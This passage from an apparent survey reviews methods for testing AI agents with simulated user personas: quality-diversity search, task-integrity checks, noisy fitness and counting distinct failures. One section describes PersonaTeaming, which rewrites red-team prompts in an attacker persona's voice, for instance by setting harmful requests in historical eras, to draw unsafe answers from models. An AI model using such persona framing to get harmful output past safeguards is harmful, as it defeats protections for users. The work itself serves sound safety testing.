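In Khedar and colleagues' study of 49,331 conversations, agents achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time with the hardest user profile and 67.0% with the easiest, according to a language model judge. The results support testing combinations of features. Agents did 10.9 percentage points worse with the error-prone profile than with the tech-savvy one when requests were simple, and 18.3 points worse when requests were vague. Khedar and colleagues describe the effects of profile and vagueness as additive, but these figures suggest that vagueness lowers performance more when the user also makes mistakes, which a developer who varied one feature at a time would have missed.

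Zhang, Ling and colleagues, in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, start instead from the ways an agent might fail. To test an agent for an online marketplace, they built simulated sellers with seven adjustable personality dimensions and ten adversarial archetypes, which are ready-made difficult characters. They designed the archetypes by listing five ways they expected agents to fail and using a greedy set-cover procedure, which repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most items still uncovered. Each archetype fixes several features together, so the choice of archetype works as a single descriptor with ten values. The archetypes are most likely to reveal the failures their designers already expected.

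Deng and colleagues' schema has six parts and covers all four kinds:

- the user's background
- her emotional vocabulary
- her behavioral tendencies, such as avoidance or provocation
- her attitude toward the assistant
- how she accepts or rejects empathy and responsibility
- her underlying goal

A language model extracted these profiles from 298 written dialogues about ethically sensitive situations. Background belongs with persona, vocabulary with style, and tendencies mostly with tactics. The two items on attitude and responsibility could go under persona or tactics. "Goal" means something different here than in τ²-bench. A user who wants to feel less guilty has a motive, but we can't check a database to see whether she has achieved it.

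### Does the simulated user behave as prescribed?

All these schemas supply prescribed descriptors, and several studies have found that simulators often don't behave as prescribed.

The model playing the user may ignore a trait it was given. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on detailed profiles with hundreds of attributes. For instance, a model playing a vegan had to order a meal in a task that did not mention diet, and a program inspected the order. The best of 20 model configurations passed 84.7% of the tasks. Depending on the configuration, only 37.9% to 64.3% of scenarios passed in all four settings (a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program). Models also did worse when they had to maintain several traits at once, as a grid with several descriptors requires. Even if two traits each held 84.7% of the time independently, both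 would hold only about 72% of the time. The tasks were everyday errands, so the rates for difficult customers may differ.

The opposite problem is exaggeration. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *RealUserSim* that models told to play an angry or upset customer often overdo it, even adding stage directions such as "sniffling". This effect, which the researchers call directive amplification, varies widely in strength between models. The cell for angry travellers could therefore contain a caricature, and its contents could change when the developer switches simulators.

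Zhu and colleagues got closer to real behavior by pairing each instruction with examples from a real person's messages, which show how far to take it. A language model judge compared simulated conversations with the originals on five dimensions and found a match in 45.3% of its judgements, up from 24.2% without these profiles. Wording was the hardest to imitate, with a match rate of 26.2%.

Changing the simulator can also change how difficult a persona is. Xie and colleagues found a persona using GPT-5.4 as the simulator, then gave the same text to two other models. In the telecom domain, the persona lowered the agent's score by 25.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4, but by only 4.3 and 4.9 points with the other simulators. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may act out the same instructions differently, but they did not measure this directly.

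Equal steps on a numerical setting's scale may not produce equal changes in behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested how their seven personality dimensions affected measurable features of the conversations. The effect was large in 41% of the dimension–feature pairs, with Cohen's *d* above 0.8, meaning that the averages differed by more than 0.8 times the typical spread within a group. However, they found a strong linear relationship in only 19% of pairs.

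Suppose a developer divides impatience into four equal ranges. If the simulated user behaves almost identically from 0 to 0.6 and becomes abrupt above that, the first two cells hold the same kind of user, and most of the change happens within the last two. All four cells could be filled, but the archive would contain only two distinct levels of impatience.

A developer can test whether a simulator follows its directives before running a search. *Intent Speaks Louder* uses 48 partly finished conversations, chosen so that each of the six directives would make sense as the next move. The simulator writes one message for every directive in every conversation, or 288 messages. The test measures how often a message carries out its directive and how many different directives the simulator carries out in the same conversation. The second measure distinguishes a simulator that is sometimes inaccurate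 from one that does much the same thing whatever the directive.

Alternatively, a developer can use measured descriptors, which are computed from the conversations themselves. Zhou and colleagues measure four groups of behavior that could serve as descriptors: communication style, how much information the user gives per turn, how she seeks clarification and how she reacts to errors. A developer could then place a traveller in the "withheld" row because she revealed few facts per message, regardless of her persona text.

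Measured descriptors depend on the agent as well as the user. If the agent makes no mistakes, the user's reaction to errors can't be measured. An impatient traveller may seem calm because the agent helped her immediately. If a patient traveller seems angry because the agent asked her the same question five times, the descriptor is partly a record of the agent's failure, which makes it less useful for explaining that failure. The measurements also vary between rollouts, so the developer should average them over several.

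A reasonable compromise is to choose a target cell when writing the persona, then file the persona by how the user actually behaves. The search can then focus on weak cells, as rainbow teaming does, without assuming that each attempt reached its target. This adds little work, since measuring fitness already requires running the conversations. The user's goal doesn't have to be measured this way because the task fixes it, but the developer still has to check that the user pursued it.

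### Counting only the agent's own failures

If fitness is the agent's failure rate, a simulated user can score well by making the task impossible. For example, if the traveller gives someone else's reservation number and insists that it is hers, even a perfect agent can't help her, but a search for difficult users would keep her as an elite.

Xie and colleagues therefore define an agent's performance only over rollouts with task integrity. Expressed as a failure rate, the fitness of persona *p* is:

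*f(p)* = failed rollouts with integrity / all rollouts with integrity

They also require a minimum share of all rollouts to have integrity. Otherwise, a persona that spoiled nine out of ten conversations could still reach the maximum fitness if the agent failed in the tenth.

A user can be difficult without violating task integrity. Under Xie and colleagues' rules for customer service, a user may be vague, suspicious or wrong about the cause of her problem, and she may lie if her instructions tell her to. So the false claim of an earlier approval is allowed when the developer has written it into the instructions, and the task remains solvable because the agent can still refuse the refund. But a user breaks the rules if she contradicts her own goal, for instance by saying that she wants to exchange only a lamp when her instructions list two items.

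Some cases are harder to judge. In one of Xie and colleagues' coding examples, the agent asked several questions in one message, including which temperatures count as cold or hot. The user answered only the question about units, and the agent then made up its own thresholds and wrote a function that failed the tests. Xie and colleagues count this as the agent's failure because the user would have given the thresholds if asked again. A stricter judge might put more of the blame on the user.

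Ignoring integrity can seriously distort results. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from the persona benchmark τ-Trait, 218 for each of four traits. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated user made a task-critical error, one that could prevent even a correct agent from succeeding. The rate was 31.2% for skeptical users, 29.8% for incoherent ones, 25.7% for impatient ones and 25.2% for confused ones. The most common error was contradicting a task requirement, which happened in 17.9% of conversations. τ-Trait tells the simulated user to show a trait but does not select for the agent's failure. A search that does would favor personas that cause these errors, so the problem would probably get worse without an integrity check.

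Default users seem to make fewer such errors. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations and found task-critical user errors in 4. The tasks and reviewers differed from those in the τ-Trait audit, which may explain part of the gap.

Better simulators can reduce errors without making the user easier to deal with. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested simulated users on 500 workflows with several steps to complete in order. With the ordinary simulator, 137 workflows failed. About half of the errors were goal drift, in which the user skipped a step, tried steps out of order or gave up on one too soon. The paper's improved simulator reduced the number of failed workflows to 34. The assistant chose the right tool more than 99.9% of the time, so nearly all of these failures came from the simulated user.

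Real customers make mistakes too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) attributed 21% of the τ²-bench failures in conversations with human users to the user. The agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with people, or 75% after removing failures caused by the user or the test environment. An integrity check therefore excludes some realistic conversations. Excluding them makes sense when the aim is to find faults in the agent, but the resulting success rate will overstate how often real customers get what they want.

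A developer can enforce integrity by subtracting a penalty from fitness or by rejecting personas that break the rules too often. Rejection is safer, because a persona that breaks the rules can still score well after a small penalty if it causes many more failures. TIPER's judges read the failed rollouts and reject a persona if more than 5% of those rollouts contain a severe error by the simulated user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) also keeps integrity separate from the agent's score, and lets the judge mark a conversation as valid, invalid, or uncertain.

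The judges are language models and can be wrong. Xie and colleagues told their judges to flag an error only when the evidence was clear, so the judges may let some bad conversations through. To check the judges' decisions, people reviewed 150 failures that the judges had accepted. They agreed that the task was valid in 148 and could identify a mistake by the agent in 143.

### The cost of the search and the effect of chance

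Suppose a developer sorts travellers by three goals, four communication styles and four tactics, which gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 cells. If the search tries 20 personas per cell and tests each in 8 rollouts, it needs 48 × 20 × 8 = 7,680 conversations. Xie and colleagues estimate that 32,611 search conversations cost about $3,600 in model fees, or roughly 11 cents each. At that rate, this hypothetical search would cost about $850, plus the fees for judging the conversations and rewriting the personas.

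Eight rollouts per persona may sound like plenty, but the highest of 20 scores in a cell is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose that all the personas are equally difficult and the agent fails with each of them 30% of the time. The probability that one persona causes at least 5 failures in 8 rollouts is:

P(at least 5 of 8) = Σ C(8, *k*) · 0.3^*k* · 0.7^(8−*k*), for *k* = 5 to 8, ≈ 0.058

With 20 personas in a cell, the chance that at least one of them reaches 5 failures is:

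1 − (1 − 0.058)^20 ≈ 0.70

About 70% of cells would therefore have an elite that seems to make the agent fail more than 60% of the time. The elites' average measured failure rate would be about 61%, twice the true rate of 30%, and the QD-score would be about 29 instead of 14. A developer might conclude that the search had found 48 difficult travellers, even though none was harder than the rest.

The developer therefore has to test the elites again on fresh rollouts and discard the old scores. Twenty new conversations per elite would add 960 to the total, or 12.5%. In this example, the average would fall back to about 30%. Each elite's result would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points, so small differences between cells would mean little.

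Retesting at the end can't recover a difficult persona that the search discarded because of an unlucky score. Robotics researchers who use MAP-Elites have the same problem with noisy sensors and have developed several ways to deal with it during the search. The simplest is to test every solution a fixed number of times and use the average, as in the example above. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) note that this uses many tests and depends heavily on choosing the right number per solution.

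Adaptive sampling gives more tests to stronger solutions. According to *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), a newcomer can replace an elite only if it is still better after the same number of tests. Each time a newcomer loses, the elite is tested again, so an elite that holds its cell for a long time ends up with a reliable score.

Deep-Grid, the method in that paper, keeps several solutions in each cell and lets a new solution replace any of them, even one with a higher score, so a solution that scored well by luck can't stay forever. But according to Flageat and Cully, the method has trouble converging on the best solutions.

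*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Extract-MAP-Elites, which may be the easiest method to adapt to conversations. It reserves a quarter of the tests in each round for solutions already in the archive. It takes these out, retests them, combines the new results with the old ones and puts each solution in the cell that now fits. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can replace the elite if the elite moves to a different cell or no longer scores highest. The method matched or beat the best earlier ones on a set of standard test problems.

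Moving solutions between cells is useful because chance affects measured descriptors as well as fitness. A traveller who sounded angry in her first few rollouts may turn out to be merely hurried. If she has a high score and stays in the cell for angry travellers, she keeps out users who belong there.

These methods come from problems such as robot control, where a simulated test takes little compute. To check a finished archive, Flageat and Cully retest each elite 512 times and build a "corrected archive" from the results. For 48 travellers, this would take 24,576 conversations, more than three times as many as the search itself. Earlier studies retested each elite 50 times, which would take 2,400 conversations. Flageat and Cully also use the median of the results. With a pass-or-fail score, the median would be 0 for every traveller who makes the agent fail less than half the time, so the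 average is a better choice here.

The retest should also use tasks that the search has not seen, because a persona may be difficult only on the tasks used to select it. Xie and colleagues use three separate sets of tasks to develop personas, choose among them, and test the chosen persona. The test uses three new rollouts per task.

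## What have searches over personas produced?

Some searches over simulated people reward difficulty, as in the refund example. Others reward only variety or resemblance to real people. The users they produce may still expose faults in an agent, but the search does not favor those who do.

### Joystick users and a robot arm

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, is an early example that involved no language. It tested a robot arm that helps a person pick up a bottle. The person steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot infers from her movements which bottle she wants and moves toward it on its own. Roboticists call this shared autonomy. Samvelyan and colleagues cite the 2022 journal version in their paper on rainbow teaming.

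Each solution in the search was a scenario with a simulated person and a table of bottles. Five numbers moved the person's path up to 5 centimetres to either side of a straight line to her bottle, and other numbers set where the bottles stood. MAP-Elites mutated a scenario by adding a little random noise to all these numbers. Fitness was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of ten seconds, so the search kept the scenarios in which the robot took longest.

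One descriptor was the distance between the person's bottle and the nearest other bottle. The other was either how far her path strayed from a straight line or how rational she seemed, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis estimated from her movements. They wanted to know how erratic a person could be before the robot failed. They had little interest in the single worst scenario, which might be a person who pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout, because it is easy to find and unlikely to happen.

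Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, a strong single-objective optimizer. Each method tried 10,000 scenarios per run, and they sorted each method's scenarios into the same grid. The table shows archive coverage, averaged over five runs.

| Search method | Distance and rationality, two bottles | Distance and straying, two bottles | Distance and straying, three bottles |
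|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 22.3% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% |

CMA-ES covered less of the grid than random search in two of the three comparisons, but the scenarios it found were harder on average. In the grid of distance and rationality, the average per elite (QD-score divided by the number of filled cells) was a little over 7 seconds for CMA-ES and about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites.

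Random search did badly because varied inputs don't guarantee varied behavior. If five random numbers determine how far a path strays, they rarely all come out close to zero or all close to the maximum, so almost every simulated person is moderately erratic. A developer who draws a dozen persona traits at random would probably also get mostly middling simulated customers.

Predictably, the robot went for the wrong bottle when the person's movements were erratic. But it also failed with people who steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood directly behind the other. It reached the nearer bottle on the way to the one the person wanted, and stopped there.

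Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced both failures to a cost function in the robot's code that made the robot overconfident about any bottle it came close to. Removing one term from that function fixed an example of each failure. The erratic user and the near-perfect user were far apart in the grid, but they exposed the same weakness. The alignment of the bottles mattered a great deal but was not a descriptor. Its effect was visible because alignment could vary freely within each cell, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making it a descriptor in a follow-up search.

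The failures were also partly due to how the simulated person pushed the joystick, which was more gently as the arm approached the next point on the path. A real person could have freed the robot by pushing as hard as possible. But Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failures were not just a product of the simulation.

### Prompts for teammates

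Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*, searched over prompts instead of numbers. Language models play the members of a team in a long, multi-step task, and a quality-diversity search looks for prompts that make the teams work together in different ways. The teams' behavior has to vary, but the wording of the prompts does not have to.

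The researchers began with 54 people whose coordination and communication on the task varied widely. The simulated teams reproduced trends in these people's behavior and also showed behavior that would be hard to observe without collecting a lot of human data. Another version of the abstract mentions a follow-up study with people that found the generated behavior human-like. In a later paper, *Improving Human-Robot Interaction via a Population of Synthetic Human-like Teams*, the same group calls the method PLAN-QD and proposes using such teams in work on robots, where exhaustive studies with people are often impractical.

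The search was meant to model the range of human teamwork, not to find teammates that an agent can't work with. Its most useful outputs are team behaviors that none of the 54 people showed, but these are also the hardest to check, because they may be either rare among people or quirks of the language model. Human-likeness ratings help rule out the strangest cases, but they don't measure how often real teams behave that way.

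### Persona Generators

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) search for a program that writes personas rather than for the personas themselves. A developer gives the program a short description of a group, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few axes on which its members should differ, such as diet and budget. The program returns as many personas as the developer asks for.

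Paglieri and colleagues want a synthetic population to span every combination of traits and opinions, however rare, while most other work tries to match how common each kind of person is. They argue that when developers test an AI product, unusual users often cause the most serious failures, and a population that matches real proportions contains few such users.

The program works in two stages. First, a language model writes brief descriptions of the personas, one after another, and chooses each persona's position on the axes. The earlier descriptions are in its context, so it can place the next persona somewhere new. The model then expands each description into a full persona. These expansions don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time.

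AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve code, rewrites the program. It can change the prompts and the sampling logic but must keep the two stages. The search started from three hand-written programs and ran for 500 iterations.

To score a program, Paglieri and colleagues have it generate 25 personas for each of several questionnaires. They used a language model to write 50 questionnaires on different subjects and reserved ten for the final test. Each persona answers on a five-point scale, and its average answer on each axis is its position on that axis. The simulation clears the persona's memory after every question so one answer can't influence the next.

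Six numbers then describe how well the 25 positions fill the space:

- coverage, an estimate of how much of the space lies near a persona
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas
- the average distance between two personas
- the distance between the two most similar personas
- the radius of the largest empty region
- the difference between the personas' distribution and an evenly spread one

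No single measure of diversity would be enough. If a program puts one persona in each corner of a square whose axes run from 1 to 5, the personas' convex hull fills the square, with an area of 16, even though none of them has a moderate opinion. Adding a persona in the middle leaves the area at 16 but shrinks the radius of the largest empty region from about 2.8 to 2. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps the best program on each of the six measures in each of ten separate populations, so it can track up to 60 programs at once.

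Paglieri and colleagues compared the best evolved program with four other sources of personas. Nemotron Personas contains 100,000 personas based on US demographic statistics. "Diversity prompting" is the starting program after Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote it to produce more variety. The standard generator in Concordia, the simulation library they used, creates a life history for each person. The fourth source supplies only a name. The table shows coverage on the ten test questionnaires and the results of a separate comparison with 1,000 real people who had taken a Big Five personality test.

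| Source of personas | Coverage of the questionnaire axes | Share of the human range spanned | Personas inside the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 62.9% | 98% |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.73 | 51.5% | 100% |
| Diversity prompting | 0.65 | 54.1% | 100% |
| Concordia generator | 0.49 | 44.0% | 100% |
| Name only | 0.44 | 28.1% | 100% |

The evolved program's personas were the most varied, and only 2% of them gave answers outside the range of real people. They also came closest to the real distribution of personalities, although the search wasn't optimized for this. Personas from language models usually cluster in a small, agreeable part of the human range, so spreading them out makes them more like real people as a group. But the evolved program's personas still missed more than a third of that range.

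Paglieri and colleagues say the evolved program beat the other sources by large margins on every measure, which slightly overstates the results. On the training questionnaires, diversity prompting came closer to an even spread than the evolved program did. On the test questionnaires, the evolved program's largest empty region was only a little smaller than that of Nemotron Personas.

A more serious limit for testing agents is that the search measured what personas say about themselves. AgentPersonaBench's uneven results across questionnaires and chats suggest that a persona who calls herself impatient on a questionnaire may wait politely in a chat. Paglieri and colleagues looked for signs that the variety carries over to behavior by putting personas in a car accident caused by a distracted driver. Personas from the other sources stayed polite and cooperative, while those from the evolved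 program reacted in a range of ways, including open frustration. Paglieri and colleagues consider the available measures of variety in free text too noisy to optimize, so this evidence rests partly on reading examples.

The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma 3 27B, the model that wrote and played the personas. It only has to be run once, because the finished program can write new populations with little compute. The program also worked with two other language models, with coverage of 0.75 and 0.81.

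### How PPol writes and scores personas

PPol (Persona Policies), the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, also evolves a two-stage program, but its personas are users with a task to complete. A language model first proposes a set of people for one task and marks several traits as present or absent in each person. The traits in the starting program are terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous. The model then expands each person into 150 to 250 words of instructions, which go at the end of the simulated user's normal prompt.

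To test a version of the program, PPol runs its personas through complete conversations with an agent on five tasks. The search starts with five personas per task and works up to ten, so each test eventually takes 50 conversations. A language model then reads some of the most and least human-like conversations, writes a critique, and uses it to edit the program, including the list of traits. The search runs for at most 70 iterations.

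PPol computes 19 scores from the conversations, which together form a user's behavioral fingerprint. The scores fall into the four groups of behavior that Zhou and colleagues had used to compare simulators with people.

| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 8 | Words per message, share of very short messages, politeness |
| Information disclosure | 3 | Length of the opening message, share of identifying details given in it |
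| Clarification | 5 | Questions, signs of uncertainty, pushback |
| Reaction to errors | 3 | Emotional language, blame, changes of approach |

A program computes all of these from the user's messages by counting words and matching phrases. For instance, "I already told you" counts as pushback.

The fingerprints determine two scores. One, human-likeness, is the average probability of being human that a classifier assigns to simulated users. The classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees, trained to distinguish real users' fingerprints from the default simulator's. It was more than 96% accurate on retail conversations it had not been trained on.

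Much of that success came from message length. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulator, words per message, the share of very short messages and the variation in length together accounted for about two-thirds of the classifier's total feature importance. Real retail customers wrote about 9 words per message, while the default simulator wrote 55. A program could therefore raise its human-likeness a good deal just by telling simulated users to write less.

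PPol's coverage score compares the personas for one task with real users in the same domain. It uses a two-sided Chamfer distance, which measures how closely two sets of points match. If *F* is the set of fingerprints from the personas and *H* is the set from real users, the error is:

err(*F*, *H*) = (1/|*H*|) Σ min ‖*h* − *f*‖ over all *h* in *H* + (1/|*F*|) Σ min ‖*f* − *h*‖ over all *f* in *F*

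Before the plus sign is the average distance from a real user to the nearest persona, which is large when the personas miss some kinds of people. After it is the average distance from a persona to the nearest real user, which is large when the personas behave like nobody real. PPol then converts the error to a scale from 0 to 1:

coverage = max(0, 1 − err(*F*, *H*) / 2*d*)

Here *d* is the average distance between two real users. Unlike archive coverage, this number does not count cells.

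In a made-up example with a single feature, three real customers write 2, 6 and 10 words per message, so *d* is about 5.3. Two personas who each write 30 words are so far from every customer that their coverage is 0. If one persona writes 2 words and the other 10, the coverage is about 0.88. If both write 6 words, it is 0.75. The score therefore penalizes unrealistic personas heavily but identical ones only mildly, at least when the identical ones are in the middle of the human range.

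The search maximizes a weighted average of the two scores:

combined score = *λ*ₕ · human-likeness + *λ*ᵦ · coverage, where *λ*ₕ + *λ*ᵦ = 1

The weight on coverage grows with the number of personas per task. Coverage also protects against a weakness of the classifier, which has learned only how people differ from the default simulator. A program might find strange behavior that the classifier wrongly labels as human, but that behavior would be far from any real user's and would lower the coverage score.

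### What PPol's archive contains

PPol uses MAP-Elites to search over programs that write personas. Each solution in the archive is a whole program. The two descriptors are the program's human-likeness and coverage scores, and its fitness is the combined score. The archive therefore has no cells for particular user behaviors, such as being terse and skeptical.

Since the fitness is a weighted average of the descriptors, two programs in the same cell have almost the same fitness, so competition within cells has little effect. The grid mainly preserves different compromises, such as a program whose personas are very human-like but similar to one another, and another whose personas are more varied but less convincing. Either may be a good starting point for a better program.

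The agent takes part in every PPol conversation, but whether it completes the task does not affect the fitness score either. The search therefore does not favor customers who make the agent fail, and a developer can't look up a cell to see which kinds of user do. Xie and colleagues' comparison of PPol with TIPER is informative because TIPER does select for failure.

### How realistic PPol's users are

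*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compares four kinds of simulated user with real people. These results are for the retail tasks of τ²-bench, with Qwen3-Next as the simulator. The combined score here weights both parts equally.

| Users | Human-likeness | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.107 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Personas from one direct prompt | 0.291 | 0.100 | 0.196 |
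| PPol before evolution | 0.356 | 0.017 | 0.186 |
| PPol after evolution | 0.784 | 0.602 | 0.693 |
| Real people | 0.953 | 0.614 | 0.783 |

Coverage rose from 0.046 with the default simulator to 0.602 with PPol's evolved program, partly because PPol used ten personas for each task while the default simulator ran only once. Personas from a direct prompt are a fairer comparison, since there were also ten per task, and they reached only 0.100. Real people's coverage was almost equal to PPol's, but it was measured over groups of three conversations, so ten real customers would probably have covered more.

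The evolved programs shifted from general traits such as "terse" to specific instructions. A simulated customer might leave the order number out of her opening message, or answer only one of the agent's questions at a time. These instructions changed how the conversations went, which a plain label often doesn't. The personas included a distracted commuter, a skeptic who worries about her privacy and a forgetful older person.

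The gains appeared with all three language models that played the customer, and also when PPol's developers replaced the fingerprint with sentence embeddings or started from purely cooperative traits. The gains varied more across domains. For users who wanted programming help, human-likeness rose from 0.307 to 0.825, but coverage rose only from 0.574 to 0.609.

Results on WildChat, a collection of general conversations with AI assistants, show that simulated users can score almost perfectly on the classifier and still behave very differently from people. PPol's users scored 0.990 for human-likeness, slightly above the 0.989 of real people. Another measure compares average behavior in each of the four groups with that of people. PPol's users matched by 49.7% overall, compared with 81.4% for a separate sample of real users, and they were a worse match than the default simulator in information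 disclosure.

People's judgments are better evidence of realism. PPol's developers showed raters transcripts of retail conversations without saying whether the customer was real. After they excluded four people who failed a simple attention check, 16 raters and 87 conversations remained. The raters judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator's users. The simulated customers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, so the ratings don't apply directly to the Qwen results in the table. PPol had scored 0.657 for human-likeness and 0.608 for coverage with DeepSeek-V3.1.

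This is good evidence that an individual PPol conversation can pass for a real one. It is weaker evidence that the mix of customers is realistic, because raters judged each transcript separately and could not assess the mix. The classifier's scores correlated only moderately with the raters' judgments (0.49). The real customers in the comparison were also the paid participants from Zhou and colleagues' study. Agents trained partly on PPol's conversations did better with real people than agents trained only on the default simulator's, which suggests that the added realism has some practical value.

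A developer with records of real people could also select from them directly. In *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, Nguyen (2025) gives each simulated person a few examples of how real people responded to tasks, then chooses a set that together represents the population. As in Qian and colleagues' item-choosing problem, each addition contributes less the more the set already covers. In experiments with crowdsourcing and education data, the chosen simulated people represented real people better than the alternatives did. This approach needs no evolving program, but it can only draw on people in the data, and it doesn't look for users who cause failures.

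### PersonaTeaming

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) searched for failures by varying the attacker's persona. They started from RainbowPlus, which collects single prompts that draw unsafe answers from a model, and instructed its mutator to rewrite each prompt as a particular person might. Some personas are expert testers with a professional background and a motive, such as a political strategist. Others are ordinary AI users, described by their age, family, religion and politics.

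Both types of persona only shape one adversarial message. They don't reply to the target's answer or pursue a customer's goal, so they are not simulated users who hold a conversation. For example, the persona of a stay-at-home mother changes how an attack is worded, but it doesn't test how the model would treat a mother with an ordinary request.

The archive's descriptors are still kind of harm and style of attack, not persona. Deng, Jha and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a persona combines tone, motive and circumstances in ways nobody has to list in advance. The drawback is that the archive does not ensure that attacks come from different kinds of people.

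Some runs used one hand-written persona throughout. In others, GPT-4o invented a new persona for each prompt and rated from 0 to 1 how well it suited that prompt. The new persona replaced the current one unless its rating was lower. Personas were therefore selected on how suitable GPT-4o judged them to be, not on whether their attacks had succeeded. The table shows averages over six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Variety is one minus a measure of overlap in wording, so a higher score means more varied wording.

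| Persona given to the mutator | Success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Using a single expert persona made attacks more successful but more alike, since every prompt took on the same person's interests. Generating new experts during the search improved both success and variety. Ordinary user personas increased variety more than success, but a stay-at-home mother persona slightly reduced both.

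It is less clear that any of these personas exposed a new weakness. The historical revisionist did best by setting harmful requests in an earlier era. But judging by their most distinctive words, the successful prompts from RainbowPlus without personas also relied heavily on historical settings. Even the stay-at-home mother's successful prompts stood out for phrases such as "prohibition era" and "great depression". The personas may have helped the search exploit a weakness it had already found. The measure of variety can't settle this, because it compares only wording. The success rates also depend heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the six targets.

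Deng, Jha and colleagues also built an interface in which people write their own personas, and tried it with 11 people who test AI systems for a living. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves. The participants said the resulting prompts gave them ideas for attacks they would not have thought of, even when the prompts were not entirely realistic. They were more reluctant to push toward harmful content when writing as themselves than when writing about an invented person, and one said that writing "I" felt too close.

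## When do two failures reveal different weaknesses?

The PersonaTeaming results show how hard it is to tell a new weakness from a new way to trigger an old one. The cause of a failure is rarely obvious from a transcript, so most studies report metrics that are easier to compute, and different metrics can rank the same two searches in opposite orders.

### Five ways to count

The simplest approach is to count failing conversations after removing near-copies. A program turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and drops any conversation too close to one already kept. The count depends on the cutoff for "too close", and it grows whenever the subject changes. Two travellers may both claim they were approved earlier, one because of a wedding and the other because of a broken leg. Their conversations can count as two failures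 even if the agent makes the same mistake in both.

The number of archive cells whose elite makes the agent fail can differ from the number of faults in the agent. The same fault can cause failures in many cells, as it did with the erratic and near-perfect joystick users. Several faults can also cause failures in a single cell, because the agent may fail with the same user for different reasons in different rollouts.

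Clustering also uses embeddings, but to find groups instead of near-copies. To compare search methods, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) pools the failures from all of them and sorts the pool into clusters. A tester can then count how many clusters each method reached. But texts may cluster by subject instead of cause, and the number of clusters depends on the settings. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) grouped 961 agent failures using written explanations of each one, which should reflect causes better than raw transcripts do, and got 505 groups. When they dropped a rule that members of a group must resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders, they got 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures.

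A taxonomy is a fixed list of failure types, such as "ignored a constraint" or "stopped too early". A person or a language model labels each failure, and the tester counts the labels that occur. Labels usually describe what went wrong, not why. In Huang, Ma and colleagues' data, the category for incomplete work contained 264 failures, which their method spread across 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action and never carried it out, while others had stopped before delivering a file.

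Labels can also split one cause into several types. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the step where the error began and compares these origins with labels from MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures. A bad decision during planning was among the three most frequent kinds of origin for each of the ten most common labels. Each of these labels also covered between 4 and 11 kinds of origin. A language model did the tracing, and in 59% of the runs that a person had also diagnosed, it picked a step within one of the person's choice.

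Finally, a developer can count the causes that need separate repairs by fixing one failure and seeing which others disappear. This count comes closest to what the developer wants to know, but it takes the most work and depends on how narrow each repair is. For example, removing the agent's cancellation tool would prevent every forbidden refund, so refunds with different causes would be counted as one weakness.

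### An invented comparison

Suppose two searches test the same airline agent on a set of refund requests, some of which the policy allows. Search A finds 40 failing conversations in 20 cells, and search B finds 15 in 4 cells.

All of A's failures come from two causes. The agent trusts approvals it has no record of, and it gives in when a customer asks for the third time. A's travellers vary widely in manner and story, so they fill many cells and form six clusters of text. But every conversation ends in a forbidden refund, so the taxonomy labels them all policy violations.

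B's failures have five causes:

- The agent miscounts the 24-hour window when a booking was made near midnight.
- It assumes that any insurance covers any reason.
- It cancels the wrong trip when the customer has two.
- It gives up when a tool returns an error.
- It promises a cancellation and never carries it out.

In the taxonomy, the first two are policy violations, the third is a wrong action, and the last two are incomplete work. B's travellers are alike, so their conversations form only three clusters.

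| Count | Search A | Search B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations without near-copies | 40 | 15 | A |
| Cells with a failure | 20 | 4 | A |
| Clusters of text | 6 | 3 | A |
| Taxonomy categories | 1 | 3 | B |
| Causes needing separate repairs | 2 | 5 | B |

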